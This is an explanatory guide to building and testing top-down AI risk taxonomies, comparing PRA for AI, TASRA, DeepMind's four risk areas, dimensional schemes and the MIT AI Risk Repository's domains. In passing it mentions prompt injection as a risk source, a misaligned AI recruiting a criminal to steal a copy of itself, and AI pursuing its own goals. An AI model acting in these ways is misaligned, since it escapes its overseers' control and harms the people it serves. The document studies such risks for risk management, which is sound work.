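# Top-Down AI Risk Taxonomies: Building, Using and Testing High-Level Risk Categories

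## What a top-down risk taxonomy is and what it is for

A risk taxonomy is a hierarchy of categories for sorting risks, with rules for what belongs in each. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes such taxonomies as central to risk management in aerospace, defence and healthcare. Engineers in those fields use them in methods such as failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system could fail and what would result. The practice is newer and much less settled in AI, where dozens of competing schemes differ in their main categories and sometimes in their basic terms.

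A top-down risk taxonomy starts with a few broad categories, which its builders choose by reasoning about what an AI system is, what it can do, and whom it can affect. They then divide these categories into narrower ones until they reach particular harms. Builders of a bottom-up catalogue instead collect particular harms and group similar ones.

### The basic terms

This example shows how four of the words differ. A shop connects a chatbot to its customer records, and the chatbot tells one customer where another lives.

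| Term | Meaning | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | The property, actor or event from which a risk arises | The chatbot's connection to the customer records |
| Hazard | A condition or behaviour that could lead to harm | The chatbot answers questions about any customer without checking who is asking |
| Harm | An actual injury or loss to people, organisations, society or the environment | A stranger now knows where the customer lives |
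| Risk | A possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity | The chance of such a leak in a given year, taken together with how bad it would be |

Much of this vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The British product safety office, OPSS, uses the same definition of hazard and applies it to processes, premises and activities as well as products.

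The product-safety tradition defines harm narrowly. The ISO/IEC guide limits it to injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. By that definition, the leaked address is not a harm unless it leads to such injury or damage. Writers on AI have mostly widened the term. The OECD's draft definition of an AI incident, according to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, counts human rights violations alongside injury and property damage. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, include any adverse effect on individuals, groups, systems or environments, whether or not anyone intended it. The choice of definition limits which categories a taxonomy can contain, because dividing up "health, property and environment" cannot produce a category for privacy.

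The meaning of "risk" is even less stable. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives (quoted in Kovalevsky, 2023, *Understanding ISO 31000*). The definition doesn't specify whose objectives, so a shop could apply it to the leaked address and think mainly of the fine.

Most AI taxonomies try to distinguish harms that have happened from those that might. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "AI incidents" only for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line between risk, a matter of probability before the event, and harm, a setback that has already occurred. They then blur that line by counting fear as a setback too. There is some justification for this, since someone who lies awake worrying about losing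 a job to AI has suffered even if the job is safe.

### Two directions of work

An incident database, a public collection of reported events of this kind, would record the date of the shop's leak, the company involved and what was leaked. Once there are enough similar records, someone sorts them into categories based on what happened, and this one might go under "leaked contact details".

A top-down taxonomy would already contain a category such as "harms to privacy", defined, for example, as a person losing control over who knows what about them. The leak of the address meets this definition, so the category subsumes the leak, meaning that it contains the leak as an instance. The definition also covers harms that no customer of this shop has yet complained about. For example, the chatbot might infer a pregnancy from a shopping list and mention it to someone else in the household, or staff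 might read the conversation logs for amusement. An assessor who applies the definition carefully has to look for these harms. A thoughtful reader of the record of the leaked address might also think of them, but nothing in that record calls for a search.

A category needs a definition because its label alone can't settle which risks belong in it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which describes a database of risks drawn from published frameworks, uses "privacy" as its example of a misleading word. One framework uses it for a model that leaks sensitive training data, and another for freedom from government surveillance. The definition above covers both, but if it mentioned only leaks, surveillance would need another category, and the taxonomy may not have one.

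The advantage of building a taxonomy from the bottom up is detail. Rowe and colleagues took 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described harms from AI, and derived from them a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories. It includes distinct forms of privacy violation that, in their view, top-down frameworks overlook. But it cannot include harms that nobody posts about, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit over-represents people who are young, male, American and highly educated.

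Few real taxonomies are purely top-down or purely bottom-up. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) present PRA for AI, a framework that borrows a method of estimating risk from nuclear power and aerospace. Its taxonomy is about as top-down as any in the field, because they derive the upper levels from first principles about how an intelligent agent acts on its surroundings. But they fill the two lowest levels partly with failures already known from literature and practice, and they expect assessors to add more. Abercrombie and colleagues combined earlier taxonomies with more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues. Rowe and colleagues deliberately didn't use existing taxonomies when they grouped the posts, but they had first summarised each post using a coding scheme that drew on earlier classifications of AI harm, so their groups probably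 inherited a little structure from those classifications.

It helps to ask which levels of a taxonomy its builders fixed before they looked at cases, and whether a case can still change those levels.

### The reasons for having broad categories

Nobody can write a complete list of AI risks. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI called a comprehensive list "for all time" a "fool's errand" because AI and its uses are everywhere and change quickly. The body preferred to look at risks from the standpoint of vulnerable communities and the commons. Abercrombie and colleagues quote the remark and disagree. They argue that citizens, journalists and campaigners need a clear taxonomy of harms to recognise and report violations, even though one may be hard to make.

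The two positions are closer than they sound. The UN body rejected a final list of risks, but it was willing to sort them. It polled 348 experts on 14 example risk areas that it had developed from its own categories of who or what is vulnerable.

Wisakanto and colleagues' main argument for a taxonomy is that a good structure may help people extend the list of risks, even if nobody can complete it. They complain that assessors keep returning to the risks everyone already talks about. In their framework, an assessor takes each category in turn and asks what could go wrong there with this particular system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, contrasts this with the more common approach of starting from scenarios selected in advance. The argument for this design is sensible, but showing that it works would require something like having two teams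 assess the same system, one with the categories and one without, and comparing what they found.

Another reason to have a taxonomy is to give people a shared vocabulary. According to the UN body, the organisations that write AI standards have no common language, and even ordinary words like "fairness" and "safety" lack agreed definitions. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues that authorities in different countries can work together on a hazard only if they mean the same thing by it. Firms also need common terms, because the European Union's AI Act requires them to keep, update and share a large amount of information about risks. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) built a machine-readable vocabulary so that other firms and authorities could understand a firm's records.

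Broad categories should also last longer than narrow ones. Khan and Prithula list 66 types of harm in 11 categories, and they intend the categories to stay the same as more types are added. Golpayegani and colleagues also had reason to want lasting categories, because they developed their vocabulary across seven successive texts of the AI Act between April 2021 and July 2024. They kept its core independent of any one technology or sector.

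A rough test of this is one of the newer harms that Rowe and colleagues found, the grief some people feel when a company discontinues their AI companion. It fits easily under "psychological and cognitive harm" in Khan and Prithula's scheme, which makes it easier to compare this year's assessment with last year's. But the category may be too broad. If a category can hold any new harm, no new harm will show that it needs revising, and few people would probably have predicted this grief from reading the heading.

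Finally, decision-makers need a summary, because a board or a regulator will not read several hundred separate hazards. The PRA for AI framework provides a report card that combines the assessors' estimates of likelihood and severity into totals. Decision-makers can weigh these totals against other evidence and against the level of risk the organisation has decided to accept.

### What a broad category can hide

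The main worry about high-level categories is also most serious in the report card. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives away two customers' addresses. One goes to someone who ignores it. The other goes to a violent man whose former partner moved to get away from him. Both disclosures harm privacy, but a summary that rates privacy risk as "moderate" describes neither accurately, and its reader can't tell that it covers the more serious case.

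Wisakanto and colleagues raise this objection to responsible scaling policies, the documents in which AI developers set out how they will handle catastrophic risks as their models grow more capable. They say these policies reduce complicated scenarios to a few coarse categories, which makes it difficult to tell how severe a risk is or to notice an unexpected one. Their own scheme also begins with only four categories, but it has four further levels below them, and assessors work mostly at the lower levels. Khan and Prithula make a similar complaint about earlier classifications of harm, which they describe as abstract, limited to a few types, and often concerned with only one level.

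Some categories are too broad to use. Slattery and colleagues could not classify some of the entries they extracted from published frameworks, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". An assessor with that phrase on a checklist could tick it for almost any system or for none.

So the danger comes more from having no detail beneath the broad top-level categories, or dropping that detail in a summary, than from the breadth itself. But people must define, fill and update each extra level, and the lower levels go out of date fastest.

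### Choosing among seventy-four frameworks

There are already many AI risk taxonomies to choose from. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the collection Slattery and colleagues maintain grew from 43 frameworks at its release in August 2024 to 74 after the December 2025 update. All but five of those appeared after 2020. The true number is certainly higher, because the search excluded non-English work and frameworks limited to one sector or one kind of risk.

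Many AI risk frameworks exist, but they typically leave out much of the field. Slattery and colleagues divide the field into 24 subdomains, and the average framework addresses 8 of them, with a range of 1 to 20. This classification is their own, and a framework may have good reasons for leaving something out. Even so, a company that adopts a typical framework will have no heading for about two thirds of the subdomains, and it is unlikely to learn this from the framework itself. Using several frameworks together helps only partly, because they may use the same name for different risks or different names for the same risk. Someone has to compare the definitions line by line to find these mismatches.

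For anyone building or choosing a taxonomy, the structure deserves attention before the individual entries. Users can quickly add a missing hazard if a suitable category exists. A missing top-level category is much harder to notice, and adding one later may mean re-sorting every entry.

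## Choosing the top-level categories

Before writing the first entry, the builder of a taxonomy has to decide which harms are in scope, what kind of thing to divide, and how to derive the categories, and then look for gaps. These decisions affect each other, so most builders will go back and forth between them. It still helps to settle the early ones first, because changing them late can mean re-sorting the entries.

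### Setting the scope

Some taxonomies cover only very large harms. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies risks to whole societies, so it would not include the shop chatbot's leaked address unless such leaks became widespread. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and Tsimerman consider only events that kill all or almost all humans. They leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and they apologise in case the omission is a moral failing. Stating the omission is useful because the five categories cover every event within the scope, and a reader who saw only the categories might assume that they cover every way AI could end humanity.

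The right scope also depends on who will act on the results. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harms from advanced AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They name four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but address only the first two. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from them unlikely. They leave out structural risks, which come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, because these often need new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to create. These exclusions are reasonable for a developer, but a government using the same four areas would need to include structural risks, since norms and institutions are its job.

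Taxonomy designers also choose between breadth and depth. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth in PRA for AI, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

### Deciding what to divide

A taxonomy can classify the properties of AI systems, the sources of risk, the people responsible or the harms. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of breakdowns between AI agents and the people around them, calls this choosing a unit of classification and warns that errors, harms, risks and functional failures are not interchangeable. In the chatbot case, the unit could be the missing identity check, the chatbot's reply or the customer's loss of privacy, and each would lead to a different set of categories.

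*AgentDoG* (2026), a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory paper on monitoring AI agents, shows the problem with mixing causes and results in one list of categories. Earlier lists of agent risks put "prompt injection" next to "unauthorized access". Prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in text that an agent will read, is a source of risk, while unauthorized access is a possible result. One event can easily be both, so anyone sorting it has to pick a category more or less at random. The laboratory instead keeps three separate lists, with 8 sources of risk, 11 ways for an agent to fail and 10 kinds of real-world harm. Each event gets a label from each list, which allows 880 combinations from three short lists.

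Listing failures and harms separately is sensible, but the two lists need definitions that don't overlap, and some of the laboratory's do. The paper treats unauthorized access as a harm in its introduction and as an agent behavior in the next section. One of the 11 failures is "unauthorized information disclosure", and the definition of privacy harm also includes unauthorized disclosure, so an event labeled as that failure will nearly always be labeled as a privacy harm too.

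The underlying rule dates back at least to Aristotle, who argued in *On the Parts of Animals* that the two sides of a division must be opposites, such as straight and bent, rather than one group defined by colour and the other by swimming. He also objected to changing the basis halfway down, for example by dividing feathered animals into wild and tame, because tameness is not a kind of featheredness. Librarians use a similar rule. The classification theorist B. C. Vickery, quoted by the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), wanted terms sorted into mutually exclusive groups called facets, each based on a single characteristic. The list "privacy, criminals, open models" would fail this rule because it mixes a harm, an actor and a way of releasing software.

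### From an agent's actions to four categories

Wisakanto and colleagues divide an AI system and its surroundings. They start with what any such system needs in order to perceive its environment, process what it perceives, act and have effects, and they arrive at four categories:

- **Capabilities** are the tasks the system can perform, such as reasoning, planning or using software tools.
- **Domain knowledge** is expertise that could enable harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity.
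- **Affordances** are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system function and interact with the world.
- **Impact domains** are the places where effects occur: individuals, society and the biosphere.

In the chatbot case, the capability is looking up a record with a software tool, which involves no dangerous expertise. The affordance is access to every customer's file, and the impact is on an individual's privacy.

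This top level contains both causes and effects, but labels which is which. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, on the project's website, calls the contents of the first three categories "source aspects" and those of the fourth "terminal aspects". An assessor connects source aspects to terminal aspects, and can start from either. Wisakanto and colleagues hope that categories derived this way will not depend on any particular technology, and they compare the exercise to the search for basic elements and relationships in physics.

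The comparison with physics is generous, because a physicist can test a proposed set of elements by experiment, while Wisakanto and colleagues leave the full derivation to a paper they list as forthcoming. It isn't obvious why there should be four categories. "General knowledge structure" is a group within capabilities, but domain knowledge has its own category. "Programmatic tool use" is a capability, while "tool accessibility" is an affordance. The second distinction is easier to defend, because training determines whether a model can use a tool, and whoever deploys the model decides whether to provide one.

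The categories are also uneven. Of the 61 aspects at the third level, 32 are capabilities, 18 are impact domains, 6 are affordances and 5 are areas of domain knowledge. All six affordances are in a single group. In a quick assessment that stops at the groups, an assessor would consider capabilities five times and the conditions of deployment once. This is probably the wrong emphasis for the shop, which bought its chatbot and controls little except the deployment.

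PRA for AI also has no top-level category for people. It puts deliberate misuse in a separate list of ways that risks spread, so an assessor who used only the four categories could describe the leak in detail without asking who wanted the address.

### Separating harms from their sources

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) were dissatisfied with existing schemes that blur harms and their sources, so *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* proposes a separate taxonomy for each. For example, the AI Risk Repository lists "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" as a risk domain, although these problems can also cause harm in the other domains. Someone counting privacy risks with such a list could miss those that a colleague had put under system failures.

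They first divide harms by how directly AI causes them. Direct harms result from a system's outputs or actions and fall into four groups: harms to other systems and operations, harmful content, societal harms, and violations of law or rights. The other branch, which they call negative externalities, covers harms from making and running AI hardware, as well as wider effects of AI development, such as inequality and conflict between states.

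For sources, they use five dimensions. Each is a separate question about the same risk.

| Dimension | Possible values | The leaked address |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, partially intentional | Depends on why the customer asked |
| Entity | Human, AI, a combination | A combination, since a customer asked and the chatbot answered |
| Failure dynamics | Isolated failure, system failure | Isolated |
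| Technical attributes | AI capability, AI inadequacy | Arguably either |
| Stage of risk emergence | Before deployment, after deployment | Before, if the shop connected the records before launch |

A "system failure" here comes from interactions between parts, not from a fault in any single part. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief collapse of the US stock market. Trading algorithms helped cause it by reacting to each other, although each was working as intended.

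The dimensions are useful mainly because they help identify countermeasures. For intentional harm, a provider can set rules on acceptable use and, for riskier models, check who its customers are. For unintentional harm, it can test more thoroughly and release the model gradually. The chatbot leak could need both kinds of measure, and the assessor can at least see from the uncertain entry in the first row what to find out.

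Some of the boundaries are hard to apply. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that the line between capability and inadequacy can blur, since a model that produces falsehoods may be good at fiction or bad at telling the truth. The chatbot is similarly hard to classify because it retrieved the record successfully but failed to check who was asking.

Gipiškis and colleagues' taxonomy of harms is less consistent than their dimensions. They define harm as damage or loss to people, property or the environment, but their entries include autonomous weapons, automated decision-making and deepfakes, which are things that might cause a loss. One reason may be that they took most of the direct harms from two existing lists. An author who derives the upper levels carefully can still end up mixing harms with their causes by borrowing entries from older lists.

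### Asking who was responsible

TASRA divides harms by the people whose actions led to them. Critch and Russell assume that AI technology has caused harm on the scale of a society, then ask up to five questions in a fixed order, stopping at the first "no", which determines the type of harm.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
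| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: "bigger than expected" | Next question |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: "worse than expected" | Next question |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Next question |
| Are they primarily acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

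One of their invented stories illustrates this. A team builds a chatbot that helps people with stress, and a six-month trial goes well. A free version then spreads until more than half of people in their twenties use it. The bot often advises users to distance themselves from whatever is stressing them, and groups of friends quit their jobs or leave college together. One team built the bot and did not expect it to change society, so the harm is Type 2. If the team had aimed for mass adoption and thought the bot was safe, the same harm would be Type 3. If the team had foreseen the danger and gone ahead for profit, the harm would be Type 4.

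The software and the damage are identical in all three versions. Separating them by what the creators expected and whether they cared makes sense if the purpose is to decide how to prevent a repeat, because better forecasting might help a team that misjudged its product, while a team that didn't care needs outside pressure. But an assessor then has to know what the creators expected, and a company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason to say it expected nothing. These questions are easier to answer before release, when the team is still writing down its plans.

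The questions also concern creators much more than users. Suppose a criminal uses a company's general-purpose model to attack hospitals. The criminal didn't create the model, so the case would probably fall under Type 2 or Type 3, depending on what the company expected. Shah and colleagues would call this misuse, which they define by the user's intent. They chose their four areas so that risks in the same area would need similar countermeasures, and stopping a malicious user takes very different measures from stopping a malicious AI system.

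### Describing a risk in several ways at once

A builder doesn't have to choose one main division. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes six catastrophic risks from the literature and describes each along seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether it comes from an AI system's competence or its failure
- whether humans, AI or both bring it about
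- whether it involves one agent or several
- whether the causal path is linear, or has features such as feedback loops
- whether the effects stay with those involved or spill over to others
- whether the harm is a first-order effect or a consequence of an earlier one

For example, Chin describes cyber offence as intentional, competent, single-agent and linear. Geopolitical risk, in which a race to develop AI leads to war, is unintentional, non-linear and second-order, and its effects reach outsiders. Chin lists countermeasures for many of the individual values, so a builder who identifies a new multi-agent risk can start with the measures listed for multi-agent risks in general.

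However, different risks can have similar values on these dimensions. Chin notes that AI-designed nanoweapons and AI-enabled state surveillance have values similar to those of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although they cause harm in quite different ways. Chin therefore also draws a separate causal pathway for each of the six risks.

Assigning the values also takes judgement. Chin describes the competence and order of "gradual loss of control" as variable in the text, but lists them as competent and first-order in the summary table. Chin classes biological weapons as "internalized", defined as having consequences mostly confined to those directly involved in the activity. That does not seem to fit an epidemic, whose victims may have had no part in the activity. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and these cases suggest that the values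 need written rules too, with worked examples and preferably a second person to check the assignments.

### The limits of exhaustive categories

Exhaustive categories, which together cover every case, are easy to produce. Any yes-or-no question creates them, since everything is either X or not X. Critch and Russell took the technique from fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with a failure they want to avoid and branch out through the conditions that could lead to it. If every set of branches is exhaustive, the endpoints cover every possible case.

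They acknowledge that being exhaustive achieves little by itself. Dividing all harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would be exhaustive but useless. They think a taxonomy is worthwhile only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

The weakness is usually in the "not X" category. Aristotle pointed out that feathered animals can be divided further by kind of feather, but there are no kinds of featherlessness. Five of TASRA's six types are likewise defined by a "no" answer, and Critch and Russell divide none of them further. Type 1, where no single group is accountable, includes both the Flash Crash and an imagined future in which fully automated companies trade among themselves until they exhaust the resources humans need. Critch and Russell call this type a hedge in case the others are not exhaustive.

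TASRA argues that Type 1 risks, which are harms without a responsible party, call for regulation of algorithms, an institution that monitors how algorithms behave in combination, and a new technical discipline to support both. A regulator could use these proposals, but an engineer who learns that a risk is Type 1 still doesn't know where in the system to look.

Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy has a similar problem. It divides events caused by an intent to kill into four categories, according to whether the intent was that of a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. All unintentional events go into one category with a single story under it, so an assessor who worries about accidents has less to work through than one who worries about deliberate killing.

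Aristotle's remedy was to define each group by many features at once, which makes negative terms usable again. "Unintentional" conveys very little about a risk on its own, but Chin's description of gradual loss of control as "unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear" is fairly informative. This is a good argument for using several dimensions where a single chain of questions would produce large negative categories.

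Another option is to include a leftover category and clearly label it as one. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) classifies threats to AI agents along four dimensions, one of which is how the agents are arranged. It has a code for multi-agent systems whose arrangement nobody can reliably determine, and specifies that the code is not a general label for multi-agent systems. A builder can count the entries in such a category, and if there are many, the other categories need work.

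### Looking for gaps

Even logically complete categories may not prompt anyone to think of a particular risk. An easy test is to take a risk that has little to do with how a model behaves, such as carbon emissions from data centres, and see which category it would fit.

The environmental harms of running AI fit clearly into Gipiškis and colleagues' taxonomy, under harms from running AI hardware. In TASRA they would probably be Type 4, since Critch and Russell give pollution as an example of a side effect that creators may knowingly allow. PRA for AI covers the damage under the biosphere, but its three source categories all describe the AI system and its means of interaction. The nearest is perhaps "resource access", one of the affordances, which an assessor could easily take to mean the resources the system can reach, not those it consumes. An assessor using PRA for AI would therefore have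 a good chance of finding this risk by starting from the harm, but might miss it by starting from the system.

This test is best run with help from people who did not build the categories. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on predefined categories and examples and overlook unusual risks. This presumably applies even more to the people who defined the categories.

### Whether categories may overlap

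Aristotle required, among other things, that a sound division give every group exactly one place. Consultants now call such categories "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive". Builders of AI taxonomies disagree about whether categories must be mutually exclusive.

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap. They argue that real AI risks are interconnected and often don't fit strict boundaries, and that overlapping categories give better coverage and make interactions easier to analyse. In PRA for AI, an assessor could find the chatbot leak while considering tool use, access control or individual privacy, and if they missed it under one of these, they could still find it under the other two. However, the totals may count the same risk several times.

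Gipiškis and colleagues intend the values within each dimension to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because their dimensions can be combined freely, so one risk can be unintentional, human-caused and a system failure. They also get exclusive values partly by adding mixed ones, such as "partially intentional" and "a combination of humans and AI", which turn the overlap into a category. If a risk's cause is recorded only as "a combination of humans and AI", the record doesn't show which part the human played.

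Critch and Tsimerman instead go through the categories in a fixed order and put each event into the first one that fits. This guarantees one place per event, but the order affects the result. In one of their stories, robotics companies and governments go to war and one company releases a deadly pathogen. They put this story under institutions, but a reader who thought the governments' attacks showed an intent to kill would have to put it under states, because states come earlier in the order.

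Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are not a categorization, because they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They advise applying the countermeasures for both, though they say future work should look for measures specific to such combinations.

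The choice between exclusive and overlapping categories should depend mostly on what people will do with the entries. Anyone who wants to report what share of risks falls into each category needs exclusive categories, or the shares will add up to more than 100 per cent. Overlap is safer for someone searching for hazards, because a duplicate wastes only a few minutes, while missing a hazard may have much worse consequences.

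### No obviously best division

After proposing their own taxonomies, Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that there is "no obvious best way" to organise a long list of risk sources, as long as the result is useful for assessing and managing risk. Gnoli (2025) describes an influential school of classification theorists who take a similar view of other subjects, holding that every classification reflects particular purposes and that none is superior. A biologist, a farmer and an economist might differ on whether to group rice with bamboo. Gnoli also discusses a rival principle, so classification theorists have not settled the matter either. Chin found the coverage and categories of previous overviews of catastrophic AI risk fairly subjective.

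Gipiškis and colleagues go further and say that the completeness of the list matters more than its organisation. This is probably right for their own catalogue, which they designed as a checklist. It is less convincing for a top-down taxonomy, whose organisation is meant to help people extend the list.

A builder may not have to choose a single set of top-level categories. Gipiškis and colleagues sort their main catalogue by theme, put their taxonomies in an appendix as an example, and leave readers to choose whichever division suits them. If every entry has a label for every dimension, a regulator can group the list by who was responsible, and an engineer can group the same list by what failed. This takes a lot of work, since 300 entries and five dimensions would need 1,500 labels, and someone has to revise them whenever a definition changes.

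## Placing specific hazards and known harms under the categories

After choosing the top-level categories, a builder still has to fill the levels beneath them. PRA for AI shows how to work down from a category to specific risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest attempt to work upwards, by sorting risks that others have already described into a common scheme.

### From aspect categories to single hazards

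PRA for AI has five levels. The table shows one branch, using the shop chatbot's leaked address as the example, and its last two rows show what an assessor at the shop might write.

| Level | What it contains | One branch for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect category | A main dimension of the analysis | Affordances |
| Aspect group | A major subdivision of the category | Operational affordance |
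| Aspect | A specific feature of the system or its surroundings | Access control |
| Hazard cluster | Related hazards connected with the aspect | Missing identity checks |
| AI hazard | A single hazard in its setting | The chatbot gives a customer's address to anyone who asks |

Wisakanto and colleagues aim for broad structural coverage only in the top three levels. The clusters and hazards they supply are examples, and assessors have to add others that suit the system and how people will use it.

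They suggest several sources for these additions. One is the attack taxonomies that security specialists already use, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. For example, ATT&CK lists phishing as a way to get into a network. An assessor who considers what AI could add to phishing might think of deceptive messages that a model tailors to each victim, and could enter this hazard under "Psychology and Cognitive Science" in the domain knowledge category. Other sources are studies of a single sector, such as finance or biosecurity, and collections of known risks and incidents. Assessors, subject experts and people the system affects can also propose additions, with help from a language model if a person sifts its suggestions.

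The phishing example also shows that the relationship between levels changes partway down. In the top three levels, each item is a kind of whatever is above it. For example, deductive reasoning is a kind of reasoning, which is a kind of capability. Lower down, knowledge of psychology makes phishing easier, but phishing is not a kind of psychology. Wisakanto and colleagues accurately call the lower entries "aspect-adjacent", but this means that the aspects do not strictly subsume the hazards listed under them.

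The hazards are not subdivisions of the aspects, so a complete list of aspects would not guarantee a complete list of hazards, and one hazard can be adjacent to several aspects. The tailored phishing message could equally go under "Psychosocial Navigation", a capability, or "Speed & Scale", an affordance. PRA for AI allows this overlap, but two assessors may file the same hazard in different places, and anyone comparing their work would have to match the hazards one by one.

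### Collecting 1,725 risks

The version of the repository that Slattery and colleagues published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They began in April 2024 by searching Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. They then followed up citations and asked experts for suggestions, which brought the total to 17,288 records.

Two of the researchers screened titles and abstracts with software that learns from each decision and moves the most promising records up the queue. One of their conditions for stopping was a run of 50 irrelevant records, and they left 9,343 records unscreened. Stopping early nearly caused them to miss one of four papers they already knew to be relevant, because a bug had put it several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to a different model, the paper appeared within the first two records.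 The original search produced 43 frameworks, and later recommendations added 31.

Five of the researchers then copied out the categories and subcategories in each framework, keeping the original wording where they could. Each category and subcategory counts as one risk, so "privacy risks" and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" are two risks, and a risk that appears in 20 frameworks counts 20 times. The figure of 1,725 is the total number of entries in the frameworks, and the number of distinct risks must be much smaller.

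### Starting from an existing taxonomy

To sort these entries, Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, a method that reviewers of medical research developed. It has four steps:

1. Choose the published taxonomy that best suits the purpose.
2. Code the items against it, which means assigning each to a category.
3. Look for common themes among the items that do not fit, and revise the categories to accommodate them.
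4. Repeat until every relevant item has a place.

The method starts with a top-down taxonomy and then revises it from the bottom up. This is quicker than grouping all the items from scratch, but the choice of starting taxonomy influences the result, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge.

For hazards and harms, they started with two papers by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021) and *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models* (2022), which are the first and third most cited works in the repository. The 2022 taxonomy has six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It also separates observed risks from anticipated ones, which in 2022 still included fraud and help with writing code for cyberattacks.

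Slattery and colleagues revised this taxonomy in three rounds. In the first, one team member coded 100 risks and found that the most common kinds of risk that didn't fit were failures of AI systems and weaknesses in their security. The team added a seventh domain for system failures, and new subdomains for security, competition between developers and failures of governance. After coding another 100 risks, they reworded labels that applied only to language models. In the last round, they coded the remaining 577 risks then in the database and wrote a short definition for each subdomain. They also separated AI systems that pursue their own goals from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, since a system can have a dangerous capability without pursuing its own goals. The three rounds produced 23 subdomains, and the team later added one for multi-agent risks.

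The team could code 1,506 of the 1,725 risks using the resulting Domain Taxonomy. The table gives each domain's share of those 1,506 risks and the share of frameworks that mention the domain.

| Domain | Subdomains | Risks | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
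| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | 7% | 52% |
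| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

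Six of the seven domains are recognisably the areas in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy. The team added the seventh for entries that did not fit, and it now holds more risks than any other. This is probably because they started from a taxonomy of what language models might do to people and society, which had few categories for the ways that AI systems in general can fail. If the team had started with a taxonomy of robots or weapons, they might well have arrived at different domains.

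### Three questions about causes

Slattery and colleagues built a second taxonomy, which classifies risks by cause, from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Yampolskiy asks whether an AI system became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, because of its environment or independently. Combining the answers gives eight pathways.

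The coders found "cause" too vague to use, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause. They replaced it with "actor", and then with "entity" after a reviewer objected that a tool can be involved in a harm without being an actor. The final Causal Taxonomy has three questions, and each risk gets exactly one answer per question.

| Question | Answers and their share of the coded risks |
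|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent: is the risk an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
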